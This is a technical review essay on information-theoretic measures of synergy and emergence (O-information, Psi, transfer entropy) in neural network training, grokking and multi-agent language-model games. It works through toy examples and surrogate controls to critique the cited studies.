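Power and co-authors first reported grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has memorised its training data, in 2022. Researchers commonly produce it by training a small network on addition modulo a prime number, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 97, the count returns to 0 after 96, so 60 + 50 = 13. The network trains on some of the 9,409 possible sums, and researchers test it on the rest. Sivasankar (2026) writes in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* that a small transformer often fits its training set within a few hundred steps but reaches high test accuracy only thousands of steps later.

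The network keeps changing during this plateau. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how Nanda and co-authors worked out the method a trained network used for modular addition. The method uses trigonometry, treating numbers as angles so that passing 96 completes a full turn. They then looked for it in earlier checkpoints and found that it had developed gradually throughout the plateau. Test accuracy jumped when the network switched to the finished method, and the memorised answers disappeared afterwards.

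A progress measure is a quantity that tracks such hidden development. Nanda and co-authors could build theirs only after they understood the finished network. Clauw and colleagues wanted one that requires no knowledge of the task.

### O-information

They chose O-information, the balance of redundancy over synergy, written Ω. For n variables Z₁ to Zₙ, together called Z,

Ω = (n − 2) · H(Z) + Σⱼ [ H(Zⱼ) − H(Z without Zⱼ) ]

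where H is entropy. If three variables are copies of one fair coin, every entropy is 1 bit and Ω is 1. If two are independent coins and the third records whether they match, Ω is 2 + 3 · (1 − 2) = −1. A positive value means that redundancy dominates, and a negative value means that synergy does.

Ω measures the balance between redundancy and synergy, so it can be zero even when both are large. With two variables, its terms cancel and it is always zero. Its possible range grows with the number of variables. For ten variables, Ω is 8 bits if all ten are copies of one fair coin flip, and −8 bits if they are nine independent fair flips and their overall parity.

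### Searching 250 neurons for synergy

Clauw and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 250 neurons on 40% of the sums modulo 97, using five random seeds for each setting. At each checkpoint, they recorded the hidden neurons' outputs for many sums and grouped neurons with similar outputs into ten clusters. They reduced each cluster to one number per sum, then computed Ω for all 1,013 subsets of two to ten clusters. They took the lowest Ω as the network's synergy and the highest as its redundancy.

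The clustering removes some of the redundancy before measurement, because a cluster of 50 identical neurons counts only once. The entropy estimate reshapes each variable to follow a normal distribution and then uses only correlations, so it would miss a pure parity, as the Gaussian estimator did for attention heads. It does correctly give −0.21 bits when one cluster is the sum of two unrelated clusters and some noise, all three of equal variance.

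The results depended on weight decay, a setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every training step. Clauw and colleagues distinguished five phases when weight decay was low.

| Phase | Synergy | Redundancy | On new sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature learning | low | high | – |
| Emergence | rises quickly | falls | test loss peaks |
| Divergence | falls | falls | small peak in test loss |
| Delayed emergence | rises quickly | rises quickly | – |
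| Decoupling | falls | rises | test accuracy rises |

They suggest that the network first learns simple features separately, then combines them, and finally drops unnecessary combinations. The most synergistic subset also grew during the first emergence phase, but this isn't fully independent evidence because larger subsets can reach more negative values of Ω.

With a high weight decay of 2.0, the network skipped the divergence phase, going straight from emergence to decoupling, and its synergy peaked higher. A network with no weight decay but initial weights eight times larger also skipped divergence. The paper gives the low weight decay as 0.01 where it describes the training and as 0.1 elsewhere. Weight decay affects when each phase occurs, so a replication should try both values.

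The amount of training data may matter as well. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026), networks learning the same sums didn't grok completely with 40% of the data but did with 45%. Clauw and colleagues may therefore have worked near a boundary where small differences in setup affect the result.

### An early peak and a network cut in two

Clauw and colleagues propose that an early peak in synergy predicts grokking. The networks with a weight decay of 0.1 or 2 had such a peak and later generalised, while those with a weight decay of 10 or 50 had lower synergy and never generalised.

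The failed networks are a poor comparison, though. At each step, the training method, AdamW, normally multiplies every weight by 1 minus the product of the learning rate and the weight decay. With the study's learning rate of 0.03, this factor is 0.997 for a weight decay of 0.1, 0.94 for 2, 0.7 for 10 and −0.5 for 50. At 50, each step therefore halves every weight and reverses its sign before adding the new update. Such a network can hardly retain what it learns, and its low synergy may simply reflect that. Clauw and colleagues call for more models and statistical tests.

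Their last experiment tested whether the synergistic neurons cause generalisation. They extracted the most synergistic subnetwork during the emergence phase and trained it with all other neurons set to zero. At a weight decay of 2.0, it grokked in fewer epochs than the full network. With large initial weights, it took about as long. At low weight decay, a subnetwork from the delayed emergence phase reached similar accuracy, but less suddenly.

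However, in the networks that went directly into an emergence phase, the remaining neurons did almost as well when trained alone. The synergistic neurons may therefore be sufficient for generalisation, but not unusual in that respect. It is also unclear from the paper whether the extracted neurons were reset to their initial weights or kept their trained ones. If they kept their trained weights, that alone could explain the faster grokking. Training random subnetworks of the same size from the same checkpoint would test both explanations.

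### Each checkpoint on its own

All the terms in Ω come from the same checkpoint, so the measure has no time lag, and training steps are used only to track how Ω changes. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) describes progress measures in general as static measurements of checkpoints.

Synergy at one moment can occur without synergy over time, and vice versa. Suppose someone replaces a network at every step with an unrelated one, always chosen so that a third neuron records whether two others match. Ω is −1 at every step, although knowing one network doesn't help predict the next. The pair of bits whose parity tends to persist has a Ψ of 0.53 bits, but its Ω is zero, as it is for any pair.

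One couldn't simply add a lag to the 2024 method, because it selects the most synergistic subset of clusters separately at each checkpoint. The clusters may therefore differ between checkpoints, but Ψ and ΦID require the same variables at both time points.

The curves can still show when a given measure detects a kind of structure. Sivasankar shows that this time can depend on the order in which the possible answers are listed. In 60 networks that learned multiplication modulo a prime, Sivasankar counted how many neurons shared the same dominant frequency across the answers. In all 60, the structure showed up earlier when the answers were listed in an order suited to multiplication than when they were in numerical or random order, even though the activations were the same.

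A signal's appearance before grokking is weak evidence that the two are linked. Sivasankar trained 180 networks, of which 179 grokked, and all 179 had memorised their training set first. Anything that changes during memorisation will therefore precede grokking. The time at which structure appeared also poorly predicted when a run would generalise (rank correlation 0.18). Sivasankar had earlier described this signal as a causal precursor of grokking, but withdrew the claim. The early synergy peak needs the same test, to see whether, among runs that grok, those with an earlier peak also generalise earlier.

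### Which way does Ω turn?

In October 2026, Riedl and Rosas predicted that Ω of the hidden representation is positive during memorisation and turns negative during the jump in test accuracy. They argue that redundant features and independently useful features reduce the error as soon as training begins to form them, but that a synergistic feature helps only when several weights have suitable values together, so the gradient stays almost flat until training finds such a combination. They also expect training that discourages synergy to delay or prevent generalisation but leave memorisation intact.

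A 2024 study by Clauw and colleagues has been cited as partial support for the prediction that synergy rises and redundancy falls as test accuracy rises. The study does show an early shift from redundancy to synergy, but this came before the jump in test accuracy. As accuracy rose, synergy fell and redundancy rose, contrary to the prediction.

This counts against the prediction without refuting it, because the study didn't measure the sign change that Riedl and Rosas predict. Its plots rescale both quantities to run from 0 to 1. The sign couldn't have changed anyway, because the search included pairs, for which Ω is zero, so the lowest value could never be above zero and the highest could never be below it. A direct test would compute Ω for the same set of neurons throughout training. It would also need a clearer criterion for failure. Riedl and Rosas say that a smooth drift of Ω with training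 accuracy would falsify their prediction, but they don't mention an abrupt turn in the opposite direction.

A study from the previous year, which also involved Stramaglia, had found such a turn. In *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification*, Pomarico, Cilli and colleagues (2025) trained a model borrowed from quantum physics to tell dresses, sneakers and bags apart in tiny images. The model gives each image three scores, one per class. The Ω of these scores was strongly negative at first, then jumped above zero around the eighth or ninth sweep (a round of updates through the whole model), as accuracy improved. In a second model, which overfitted satellite images of farmland, Ω stayed negative throughout.

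Pomarico and colleagues regard positive Ω among the scores as a sign of successful learning. But they trained the model to give the correct class a score of 1 and the others 0. If it did this perfectly, with equally common classes, Ω would be −0.42 bits, so their positive value must come from something else the scores share. The example also differs from textbook grokking, because training accuracy levelled off near 70% and the model classified fewer than 10% of new bags correctly. Riedl and Rosas's prediction is about hidden representations, which can behave differently from outputs.

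### One run is not enough

Pomarico and colleagues also used a measure with training as its time axis, transfer entropy. This is the information that one series' past gives about another's next value, beyond what the second series' own past gives. They applied it to the parts of the model that handle each class, looking back 1 to 10 sweeps. The sneaker part helped predict the dress part, most clearly over two or three sweeps, and they conclude that the sneaker part drives the dress part's learning.

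Both parts change abruptly around the tenth sweep, the sneaker part slightly earlier. Suppose two unrelated switches each turn on once during 50 sweeps, one at sweep 10 and the other at sweep 11. Treating all the sweeps as samples of one process gives a transfer entropy of 0.10 bits from the first switch to the second. Each switch turns on only once per run, so a single run can't show whether the second depends on the first. Many runs could show whether the second turns on later whenever the first does, but even then a third factor might be delaying both.

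### The weights as a moving state

To use training as a time axis, one can treat it as a dynamical system that follows the rule

state at step t + 1 = Fₜ( state at step t, data at step t )

For the simplest gradient descent, the state is just the weights. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) notes that such a method needs no memory of its own, provided the schedule of step sizes counts as an outside input. AdamW does have a memory. For each weight with gradient g, it typically keeps two running averages:

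m ← 0.9 · m + 0.1 · g

v ← 0.999 · v + 0.001 · g²

The weight then moves in proportion to m/√v, with a correction that depends on how many steps have passed. Guo (2026), in *Delayed Optimizer-State Transport Shapes Short-Horizon Training Decisions*, points out that the process is Markovian only if the state includes the weights, both averages and the step count. The network that Clauw and colleagues trained has about 73,000 weights, so its complete state has about 219,000 numbers plus the count.

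Whether one can safely leave out the averages depends partly on the lag. A gradient's influence falls to 1/e, or about 37%, after 9.5 steps in the first average and after 999.5 steps in the second. Between checkpoints 100 steps apart, the first average loses almost all its old content, but the second keeps 90%. Over short spans, both can matter. Guo studied a network that classifies states of a simulated magnet, calculating how a small change in training would affect it several steps later, and found that accurate predictions were impossible without the averages.

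### An ensemble of training runs

A measure also needs an ensemble. Training runs can usually differ in both their initial weights and the order of their data. Clauw and colleagues computed each gradient from the whole training set, so the order made no difference. The initial weights and the choice of training sums determined everything that followed.

Five runs are far too few for this purpose. If a macrovariable takes a different value in each run at each of two training steps, counting the combinations gives an estimate of log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, of shared information between the steps. This happens even if the values are random. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten language-model runs at each of five sizes, with different seeds and data orders, but ten runs raise the maximum estimate only to 3.32 bits.

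Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) came closer to a macro-level description of training in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*. They used 40 runs per task, summarised each checkpoint by 14 statistics, such as the average size of its weights, and fitted a hidden Markov model to these statistics. The model assigns each checkpoint to one of a few hidden states and estimates the probabilities of moving between states.

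For addition modulo 113, training runs took different routes from the same starting state to the one in which they generalised. The direct route was fastest. On that route, the overall size of the weights fell by 1.68 standard deviations at the first transition, compared with 0.59 or 2.08 on slower routes. All 40 runs of a standard image classifier followed a single route and differed only in how long they spent in each state.

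One could compute EI from such a transition table, but a test of causal emergence would also need a comparable table for individual weights, which Hu and colleagues did not have. Their states are also unsuitable for Ψ. The model infers each state from the sequence of checkpoints, not from the present one alone, so the state may contain information about the past that the present weights lack.

Choosing the parts for Ψ is also difficult. A weight remains the same variable from step to step within one run, but weights with the same label may do unrelated jobs in runs with different seeds, as the matching attention heads did in models with the GPT-2 small architecture. There are also too many weights. With 40 runs, the Gaussian formula gives about 0.02 bits of shared information between two unrelated quantities by chance. Over 73,000 weights, this adds up to about 1,400 bits subtracted from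 Ψ, whatever the network has learned.

Changing the learning rate during training also affects the results, because it changes the update rule between steps. Suppose a weight starts at zero in every run and takes 1,000 random steps of equal typical size. Its value then carries 1.73 bits of information about its value 100 steps later. If the learning rate drops to a tenth for those 100 steps, this rises to 4.98 bits because the weight hardly moves. Researchers should therefore compare runs at the same point of the same schedule instead of pooling steps. They could also define the lag as the sum of the learning rates between two checkpoints, which would make the amount of movement more comparable.

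### Same loss, different futures

Researchers routinely use loss and step count to describe how far a training run has progressed, so these are the obvious candidates for a macrovariable of training. In *Training, learning and inference*, Wang (2026) tested whether they are sufficient, using thirteen training runs of nanoGPT, a small language model. Wang paired states from different runs that were similar in loss, accuracy, step count or two more technical quantities, and compared how they developed afterwards. None of these quantities was sufficient. Similar states could develop different abilities, and a run could lose an ability and later recover it.

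Another weakness of step count is that it keeps rising when part of the training process has stopped. In three runs, Wang paused updates to the weights or to the optimiser's averages, which delayed the appearance of an ability by 800 to 1,800 steps.

Different futures alone don't rule out loss as a macrovariable, because any noisy process can move from the same state to different ones, and runs receive different data. But Wang also applied the same update to matching states from different runs and kept the later data the same. The effects still differed, so part of the difference must lie in the weights and the optimiser's averages, which loss doesn't capture.

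Another analysis supports using this fuller state. Wang tried to predict how an update would change the network's answers. Adding the run's earlier history gave no consistent improvement once the predictor had information about the current answers, the update, and the weights and averages. We would expect this result if the state were nearly complete, but the analysis covers only the response to single updates, not the course of a whole run.

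Ψ can be positive even when the macrovariable is incomplete. Loss could fail to predict much of the future and still predict its own next value better than the parts do. Wang didn't test this, and thirteen runs would be too few to test it.

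## The choices compared on small worked examples

We can't know the true value of Ψ for training runs or language models, because they have too many parts and usually too few independent runs. In a network of two bits or two weights, we can list every possible case and calculate Ψ exactly, so any difference in Ψ between two time axes comes from the axes and not from estimation error.

In the first two examples, a token's state is a pair of bits (a, b). The macrovariable V is their parity, a XOR b, which is 0 if the bits match and 1 if they differ.

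### Parity across depth

Suppose a block replaces (a, b) with (a XOR b, 0), and all the bits in the text are independent fair coin flips.

| Before the block | Parity before | After the block | Parity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 00 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 00 | 0 |

With depth as the time axis, we compare a token's bits before the block with the same token's bits after it. The parity is a fair coin and stays the same, so I(V now; V later) is 1 bit. Knowing only a doesn't help to predict the later parity, which equals b if a is 0 and the opposite of b if a is 1. It is a fair coin in either case. The same argument applies to b, so

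Ψ across depth = 1 − (0 + 0) = 1 bit

With tokens as the time axis, the later state is the next token's pair of bits. Successive tokens are independent, so neither the parity nor a single bit gives any information about the next parity:

Ψ across tokens = 0 − (0 + 0) = 0

The value of 1 bit is specific to this step through depth. If an identical block follows, it receives (a XOR b, 0). The first bit now equals the parity and predicts it by itself, so Ψ is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0. Both blocks apply the same rule, but the second never receives the pairs 01 or 11. Feeding the second block random bits, as Marrow and colleagues fed random noise to each layer, would give 1 bit again.

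A block in which the bits don't interact can score just as high. Suppose it copies both bits, as a skip connection does when a layer adds nothing. The parity survives and neither bit alone predicts it, so Ψ is again 1 bit. Rosas and colleagues prove, for one way of measuring synergy, that if a system's probabilities stay the same over time, any feature that predicts its own future but is independent of every single part counts as emergent. The parity of the copied bits meets these conditions, as does the parity of two coins lying on a table.

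The variant of Ψ that subtracts each part's information about its own future gives 1 − (1 + 1) = −1 bit for the copying block and still 1 bit for the XOR block. In their methods, Rajpal and Goodman define Ψ in its original form, with V's future in every term. The earlier objections to the variant therefore apply to their training curve only if they computed the curve differently from this definition.

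### Parity across tokens

Now suppose the block replaces (a, b) with (a, a), and the texts also change. Each token is a random pair, with parity 0 throughout half of the texts and parity 1 throughout the other half.

Across depth, the later parity is always 0, because the two bits match after the block. Nothing can give information about a quantity that never varies, so

Ψ across depth = 0 − (0 + 0) = 0

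Across tokens, measured before the block, each token's parity equals the next one's. Over many texts, the parity is a fair coin, so V carries 1 bit about its own future, while a single bit carries none:

Ψ across tokens = 1 − (0 + 0) = 1 bit

All of this comes from the text, because the block hasn't acted yet. Once it has, every token has parity 0 and Ψ across tokens is zero. Any other network that read the same texts would have the same 1 bit at its input.

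The result also depends on having many texts. In a single text, however long, the parity never changes, so V has no entropy, every term is zero and Ψ is 0 instead of 1 bit. If the parity switched at one token in ten, as in the earlier two-bit example, one long text would contain both parities equally often and give the same 0.53 bits as many texts. The choice between one text and many therefore matters most for properties that a text keeps from beginning to end, such as its language.

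### Two weights during training

The smallest trainable network with more than one part multiplies its input by a weight u and then by a weight v. Its loss depends only on the product uv. Gradient flow is the idealised form of training in which the steps are infinitely small. If g is the slope of the loss with respect to uv, the weights change at the rates

du/dt = −g · v and dv/dt = −g · u

Both u² and v² therefore change at the rate −2guv, so their difference stays constant. *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2023) uses this network as its first example of a conservation law of training, one that holds for any training data.

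Let V = u² − v², and let each weight start at 1 or 2 with equal probability. The last column gives the final weights under the loss ½(uv − 1)², which pushes uv towards 1.

| Start (u, v) | V throughout | End (u, v) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | (1, 1) |
| (1, 2) | −3 | (0.55, 1.82) |
| (2, 1) | 3 | (1.82, 0.55) |
| (2, 2) | 0 | (1, 1) |

V is 0 in half of the runs and 3 or −3 in a quarter each, so its entropy is ½ · 1 + ¼ · 2 + ¼ · 2 = 1.5 bits. Since V never changes, it carries all 1.5 bits about its own future. Knowing that u started at 1 leaves V equally likely to be 0 or −3, and knowing that u started at 2 leaves 0 or 3. Either way, 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so u gives 0.5 bits about V, and so does v:

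Ψ across training = 1.5 − (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5 bits

If every run starts from the same two weights, V has only one possible value and Ψ is zero. The same is true of a single training run, however many checkpoints a researcher saves.

The value of 0.5 bits also depends on using the starting weights as the earlier state. In the four runs, u initially changes at rates of 0, −2, −1 and −6, so a moment after the start its exact value identifies the run, and therefore V. The same is true of v. If the earlier state is taken at that moment instead, Ψ falls to 1.5 − (1.5 + 1.5) = −1.5 bits, even though V is still constant.

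Real training takes finite steps, which break the conservation law. *The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) reports that each step in this network multiplies u² − v² by exactly 1 − s²r², where s is the step size and r = uv − 1. A step of size 0.5 takes (2, 1) to (1.5, 0) and lowers V from 3 to 2.25. Ψ is still 0.5 bits, because 0, 2.25 and −2.25 are as easy to tell apart as 0, 3 and −3. A step of size 1 takes (2, 1) to (1, −1). V is then 0 from all four starts, and Ψ is 0.

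Training methods such as Adam scale each weight's updates separately, and *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) shows that this generally breaks the law even with infinitely small steps. In its simplest example, one set of weights learns twice as fast as the other. If v learns twice as fast as u, 2u² − v² stays constant instead. From the four starts it takes the values 1, −2, 7 and 4, so it has 2 bits of entropy. Each weight gives 1 bit about it, so Ψ is 2 − (1 + 1) = 0. A quantity can therefore be perfectly conserved without being emergent as Ψ measures it.

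In most of the positive results so far, V is the same at both moments. In those cases we can put "V now" in place of "V later", and the formula becomes

Ψ = entropy of V − [ I(X₁ now; V now) + … + I(Xₙ now; V now) ]

which refers to only one moment. Once V is conserved, Ψ depends on how V relates to the parts at the start and not on how they behave afterwards. If we never train the two weights at all, Ψ is still 0.5 bits.

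### Separating interaction from storage and shared input

A high Ψ can thus come from parts that interact, from parts that each keep their own state, or from an outside signal that drives them all. Surrogate tests help tell these cases apart. A surrogate is an altered copy of the data that keeps some features and destroys others. If a measure has the same value on the surrogate, the destroyed features can't be responsible for it. *Surrogate time series* describes the aim of such tests as finding the least interesting explanation that the data can't rule out.

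The simplest surrogate shuffles the moments of a recording. This also destroys each signal's autocorrelation, its resemblance to its own recent past. *Nonlinear multivariate analysis of Neurophysiological Signals* warns that autocorrelation can affect measures of coupling between two signals. A surrogate should therefore keep each signal's own dynamics and destroy only the relation between the signals.

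Suppose two independent bits each keep their value with probability 0.9 at every step. Their parity stays the same if both bits keep their values or both flip, which has a probability of 0.82. The parity carries 0.32 bits of information about its own future, and neither bit alone carries any information about the parity's future, so Ψ is 0.32 bits. If we shuffle the time steps but keep each pair of bits together, Ψ falls to zero, and the original value looks like evidence of a collective effect. If we instead shift one bit's recording by, say, 500 steps relative to the other's, each bit keeps its own dynamics and Ψ stays at 0.32 bits, which correctly shows that the bits didn't need to interact to produce that value.

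Shifting isn't possible when each run has only two moments, as with a block or a pair of checkpoints. Instead, we can combine the first part's earlier and later values from one run with the second part's from another. This also preserves how each part changes over time and destroys any relation between the parts.

We can test for shared input with an intervention, changing one part at the earlier moment and checking whether the later V changes. Mediano and colleagues attribute the difference between prediction and causation to unmeasured variables. In the second toy example, the unmeasured variable is whatever fixed the parity of the text.

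Rosas and colleagues also offer a companion to Ψ called Δ (delta), which is the largest value, over all parts j, of

I(V now; Xⱼ later) − [ I(X₁ now; Xⱼ later) + … + I(Xₙ now; Xⱼ later) ]

A value above zero is enough to show downward causation, which means that V predicts a part's future beyond what the single parts predict. The table shows the results of these tests on the toy examples, in bits. For the weights, the later moment is the end of training.

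| Example | Ψ | Ψ after swapping parts between runs | Does changing one part change the later V? | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR block, across depth | 1 | 0 | Yes | 1 |
| Copying block, across depth | 1 | 1 | Yes | −1 |
| Text with fixed parity, across tokens | 1 | 0 | No | 0 |
| Two weights, trained | 0.5 | −0.22 | Yes | 0.5 |
| Two weights, never trained | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | −0.5 |

The copying block and the untrained weights, whose parts never affect one another, fail the swapping test. The text passes it because the two bits of a token depend on each other through the parity that the text gives both. The text fails the intervention test, but the copying block passes it. Only the XOR block and the trained weights pass both tests.

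Δ is positive in the same two examples, but measuring it can't replace an intervention. If the first bit of each new token in a text were the parity of the previous token, Δ would be 1 bit across tokens, regardless of what the network did. Rosas and colleagues also treat a positive Ψ as a sign of causal decoupling, or persistent synergy, if V gives no information about any single part's future. The copying block meets this criterion too, although its parity persists only because each individual bit persists.

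### Rounds of a guessing game

Riedl applied such controls to groups of language models in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025; published at ICLR 2026). Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The copies didn't know the group's size or one another's guesses. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

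Each time step is one round of the game, and the lag is one round. Each part is an agent's guess minus an equal share of the target, and V is the sum of these differences, which is the group's error. Riedl reduced every quantity to two values, high or low, because a game has few rounds. One prompt gave only the rules (the plain condition), another added a personality for each agent, and a third also told the agents to think about what others might do. Each condition had 200 groups.

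Agents can influence each other only through the feedback, which they all receive. If all ten agents respond to it identically, the group can swing between too high and too low indefinitely. The current value of V then gives 1 bit of information about its next value, which predicts it perfectly, but so does each of the ten guesses, so Ψ is 1 − 10 = −9 bits. To reach the target, the agents usually have to respond differently from one another.

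Riedl's main control reorders the rounds in blocks of two, but the paper describes it inconsistently. The main text says that the surrogates preserve each agent's own dynamics while disrupting the alignment between agents, as shifting one recording against another would. The appendix says that all agents' rounds move together, which preserves the alignment within each block and disrupts the order of events.

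The joint version can make autocorrelation look like a collective effect. Reordering in blocks of two keeps about half of the neighbouring pairs. For the two unrelated bits, it would lower Ψ from 0.32 to 0.08 bits, leaving an apparent excess of 0.24 bits. Riedl reduced this risk by removing each agent's linear trend over the game before shuffling, which corrects for a steady drift in the guesses but not for other forms of persistence.

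About 3.5% of the groups had a Ψ significantly higher than in their own shuffled games at the 5% level, which is no more than chance would produce. Combining all the groups' p-values still gave an overall p below 10⁻¹⁶. With Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, 3.3% of groups were significant and the combined p was 1. The combined results must therefore reflect the other p-values, perhaps through a slight tendency across many groups, and they don't identify any particular group as emergent.

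Riedl also subtracted the median Ψ of the shuffled games from each group's Ψ. With trends removed, the median corrected value was 0.073, and values were significantly above zero in all three conditions. But a corrected value above zero doesn't provide the guarantee that a positive Ψ does. The largest corrected value was 4.88, yet a V with two possible values can't carry more than 1 bit about its future, so the shuffled games for that group must have had a median Ψ below −3.8. This was probably because the game was short and the formula subtracted ten overestimated terms.

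Riedl also controlled for the shared feedback by simulating naive agents that follow a fixed binary search, repeatedly guessing the middle of the remaining range, and subtracting their behaviour from the real agents'. The results below are p-values from tests of whether pairwise synergy exceeds its shuffled control. Pairwise synergy is the information that two agents' present guesses together give about their next two guesses and that neither gives alone, measured here with three levels per guess instead of two.

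| What Riedl removed first | Plain | Personalities | Personalities and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear trends | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.991 |
| Behaviour of naive searchers | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

The choice of control reverses the answer. Riedl trusts the control with naive searchers more, because it isolates synergy beyond what agents would show by following the feedback independently. That is a good reason, but 0.025 is modest evidence after so many tests. A direct test would replace a group's feedback with feedback recorded from another game, so that the group's guesses no longer affected the feedback its agents received. Any remaining synergy would have to come from shared input or from the agents' separate habits.

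Riedl sometimes used a further control, which exchanges guesses among the agents within each round to test whether it matters who made them. This control can't provide evidence of emergence when the measure is Ψ. V is a sum, so exchanging guesses leaves it unchanged and affects only the terms that the formula subtracts. Apart from sampling error, mixing the agents can't raise those terms, so Ψ can't fall. The control is more useful for Riedl's test of how much three agents predict beyond the best pair.

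### The cases side by side

The table compares the three toy examples with the guessing game. The ensemble and lag rows cover two of the five requirements on a time axis, and the rows below them cover the other three.

| | XOR block | Text with fixed parity | Two weights | Guessing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time axis | Depth | Tokens | Training | Rounds |
| Tracking axis | Position of the block: 1 bit at the first, 0 at the second | Depth: 1 bit before the block, 0 after it | Starting moment: 0.5 bits at the start, −1.5 just after | None; Riedl compares prompts |
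| Parts | Two bits | Two bits | Two weights | Ten agents' guesses |
| Ensemble | Independent random bits | Many texts, half with each parity | Four equally likely starts | Rounds of one game, with 200 games per prompt |
| Lag | One block | One token | Any | One round |
| Same variables at both ends | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A rule that repeats | Yes, but not in an ordinary transformer | Yes | Yes, with fixed data | Partly: the prompt stays the same, but the history grows |
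| A complete state | Yes | Yes, for predicting the text | Yes, but not with Adam | No: agents also use earlier rounds |
| What a positive result shows | The block preserves a property that neither bit reveals | The text has such a property, whatever the network does | Runs keep a difference that neither starting weight fully reveals | The group's error predicts itself better than the guesses do separately |

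The toy examples meet nearly all of the five requirements, but their positive results mean very different things. Meeting the requirements makes a value of Ψ well defined, but it doesn't show what produces that value.

### Riedl and Rosas's reporting rules

Riedl and Rosas propose rules for reporting such results. Researchers should state the lag, report at least one alternative, and compare results over time with a block-shuffled control. For other data, they should use a control that exchanges the parts or simulates behaviour without synergy. They should also justify their choice of parts and of V, and try an alternative for each. The rules allow exceptions if the researcher gives a reason.

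All three toy examples have a clear lag, but changing it doesn't change Ψ, because V is conserved. Ψ is 1 bit across two XOR blocks, 1 bit between tokens ten apart, and 0.5 bits for any later moment of training. Changing the starting point is much more informative, because Ψ drops to 0 when the measurement starts at the second XOR block and to −1.5 bits when it starts just after training begins. Studies that use depth or training as the time axis should therefore report results for an alternative starting point as well as an alternative lag.

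Swapping parts between runs is more suitable for the XOR block and the two weights than block shuffling or exchanging the two bits within a moment. Block shuffling doesn't apply because each run has only two moments, and exchanging the bits leaves their parity unchanged.

For the text with fixed parity, reordering the tokens within each text leaves the 1 bit intact, which correctly shows that their order doesn't matter. But if the parity switches at one token in ten, shuffling in blocks of two lowers Ψ from 0.53 to 0.12 bits, so the text passes the control even though the network contributes nothing. Researchers therefore need an intervention as well as the shuffled control. Riedl and Rosas similarly say that synergy in observed data doesn't justify a causal claim.

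They also warn that a positive Ψ reflects the macrovariable and not synergy if the sum of the parts' terms is close to zero. That is true of the copying block, but the sum is also zero for the XOR block, because its parity is purely synergistic. It is safer to treat a zero sum as a reason for further tests than as proof that there is no synergy.

Riedl's experiment follows most of the later advice. Riedl states the lag, uses several controls and varies V, the number of levels and the redundancy function. However, the 2 in the robustness tests is the length of the shuffled blocks, not an alternative lag.

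The studies of single networks follow the rules about time less fully. Tolle and colleagues found a positive Ψ at a lag of one update in reservoirs that forecast well. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used a lag of one token and no time-shuffled control, and found the most synergistic heads in the middle layers. Marrow and colleagues injected independent noise, so they had no time series to shuffle. The early synergy peak that Clauw and colleagues found during grokking involves no lag, so the rules don't apply to it.

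Riedl and Rosas also recommend testing the software on small systems with known answers. One of their four test systems has two sources that each carry separate information, like the two coins that keep their faces, and MMI wrongly finds redundancy in it. The copying block and the text with fixed parity would be useful additions, because a correct calculation of Ψ gives 1 bit for both even though neither contains an interaction within the network.
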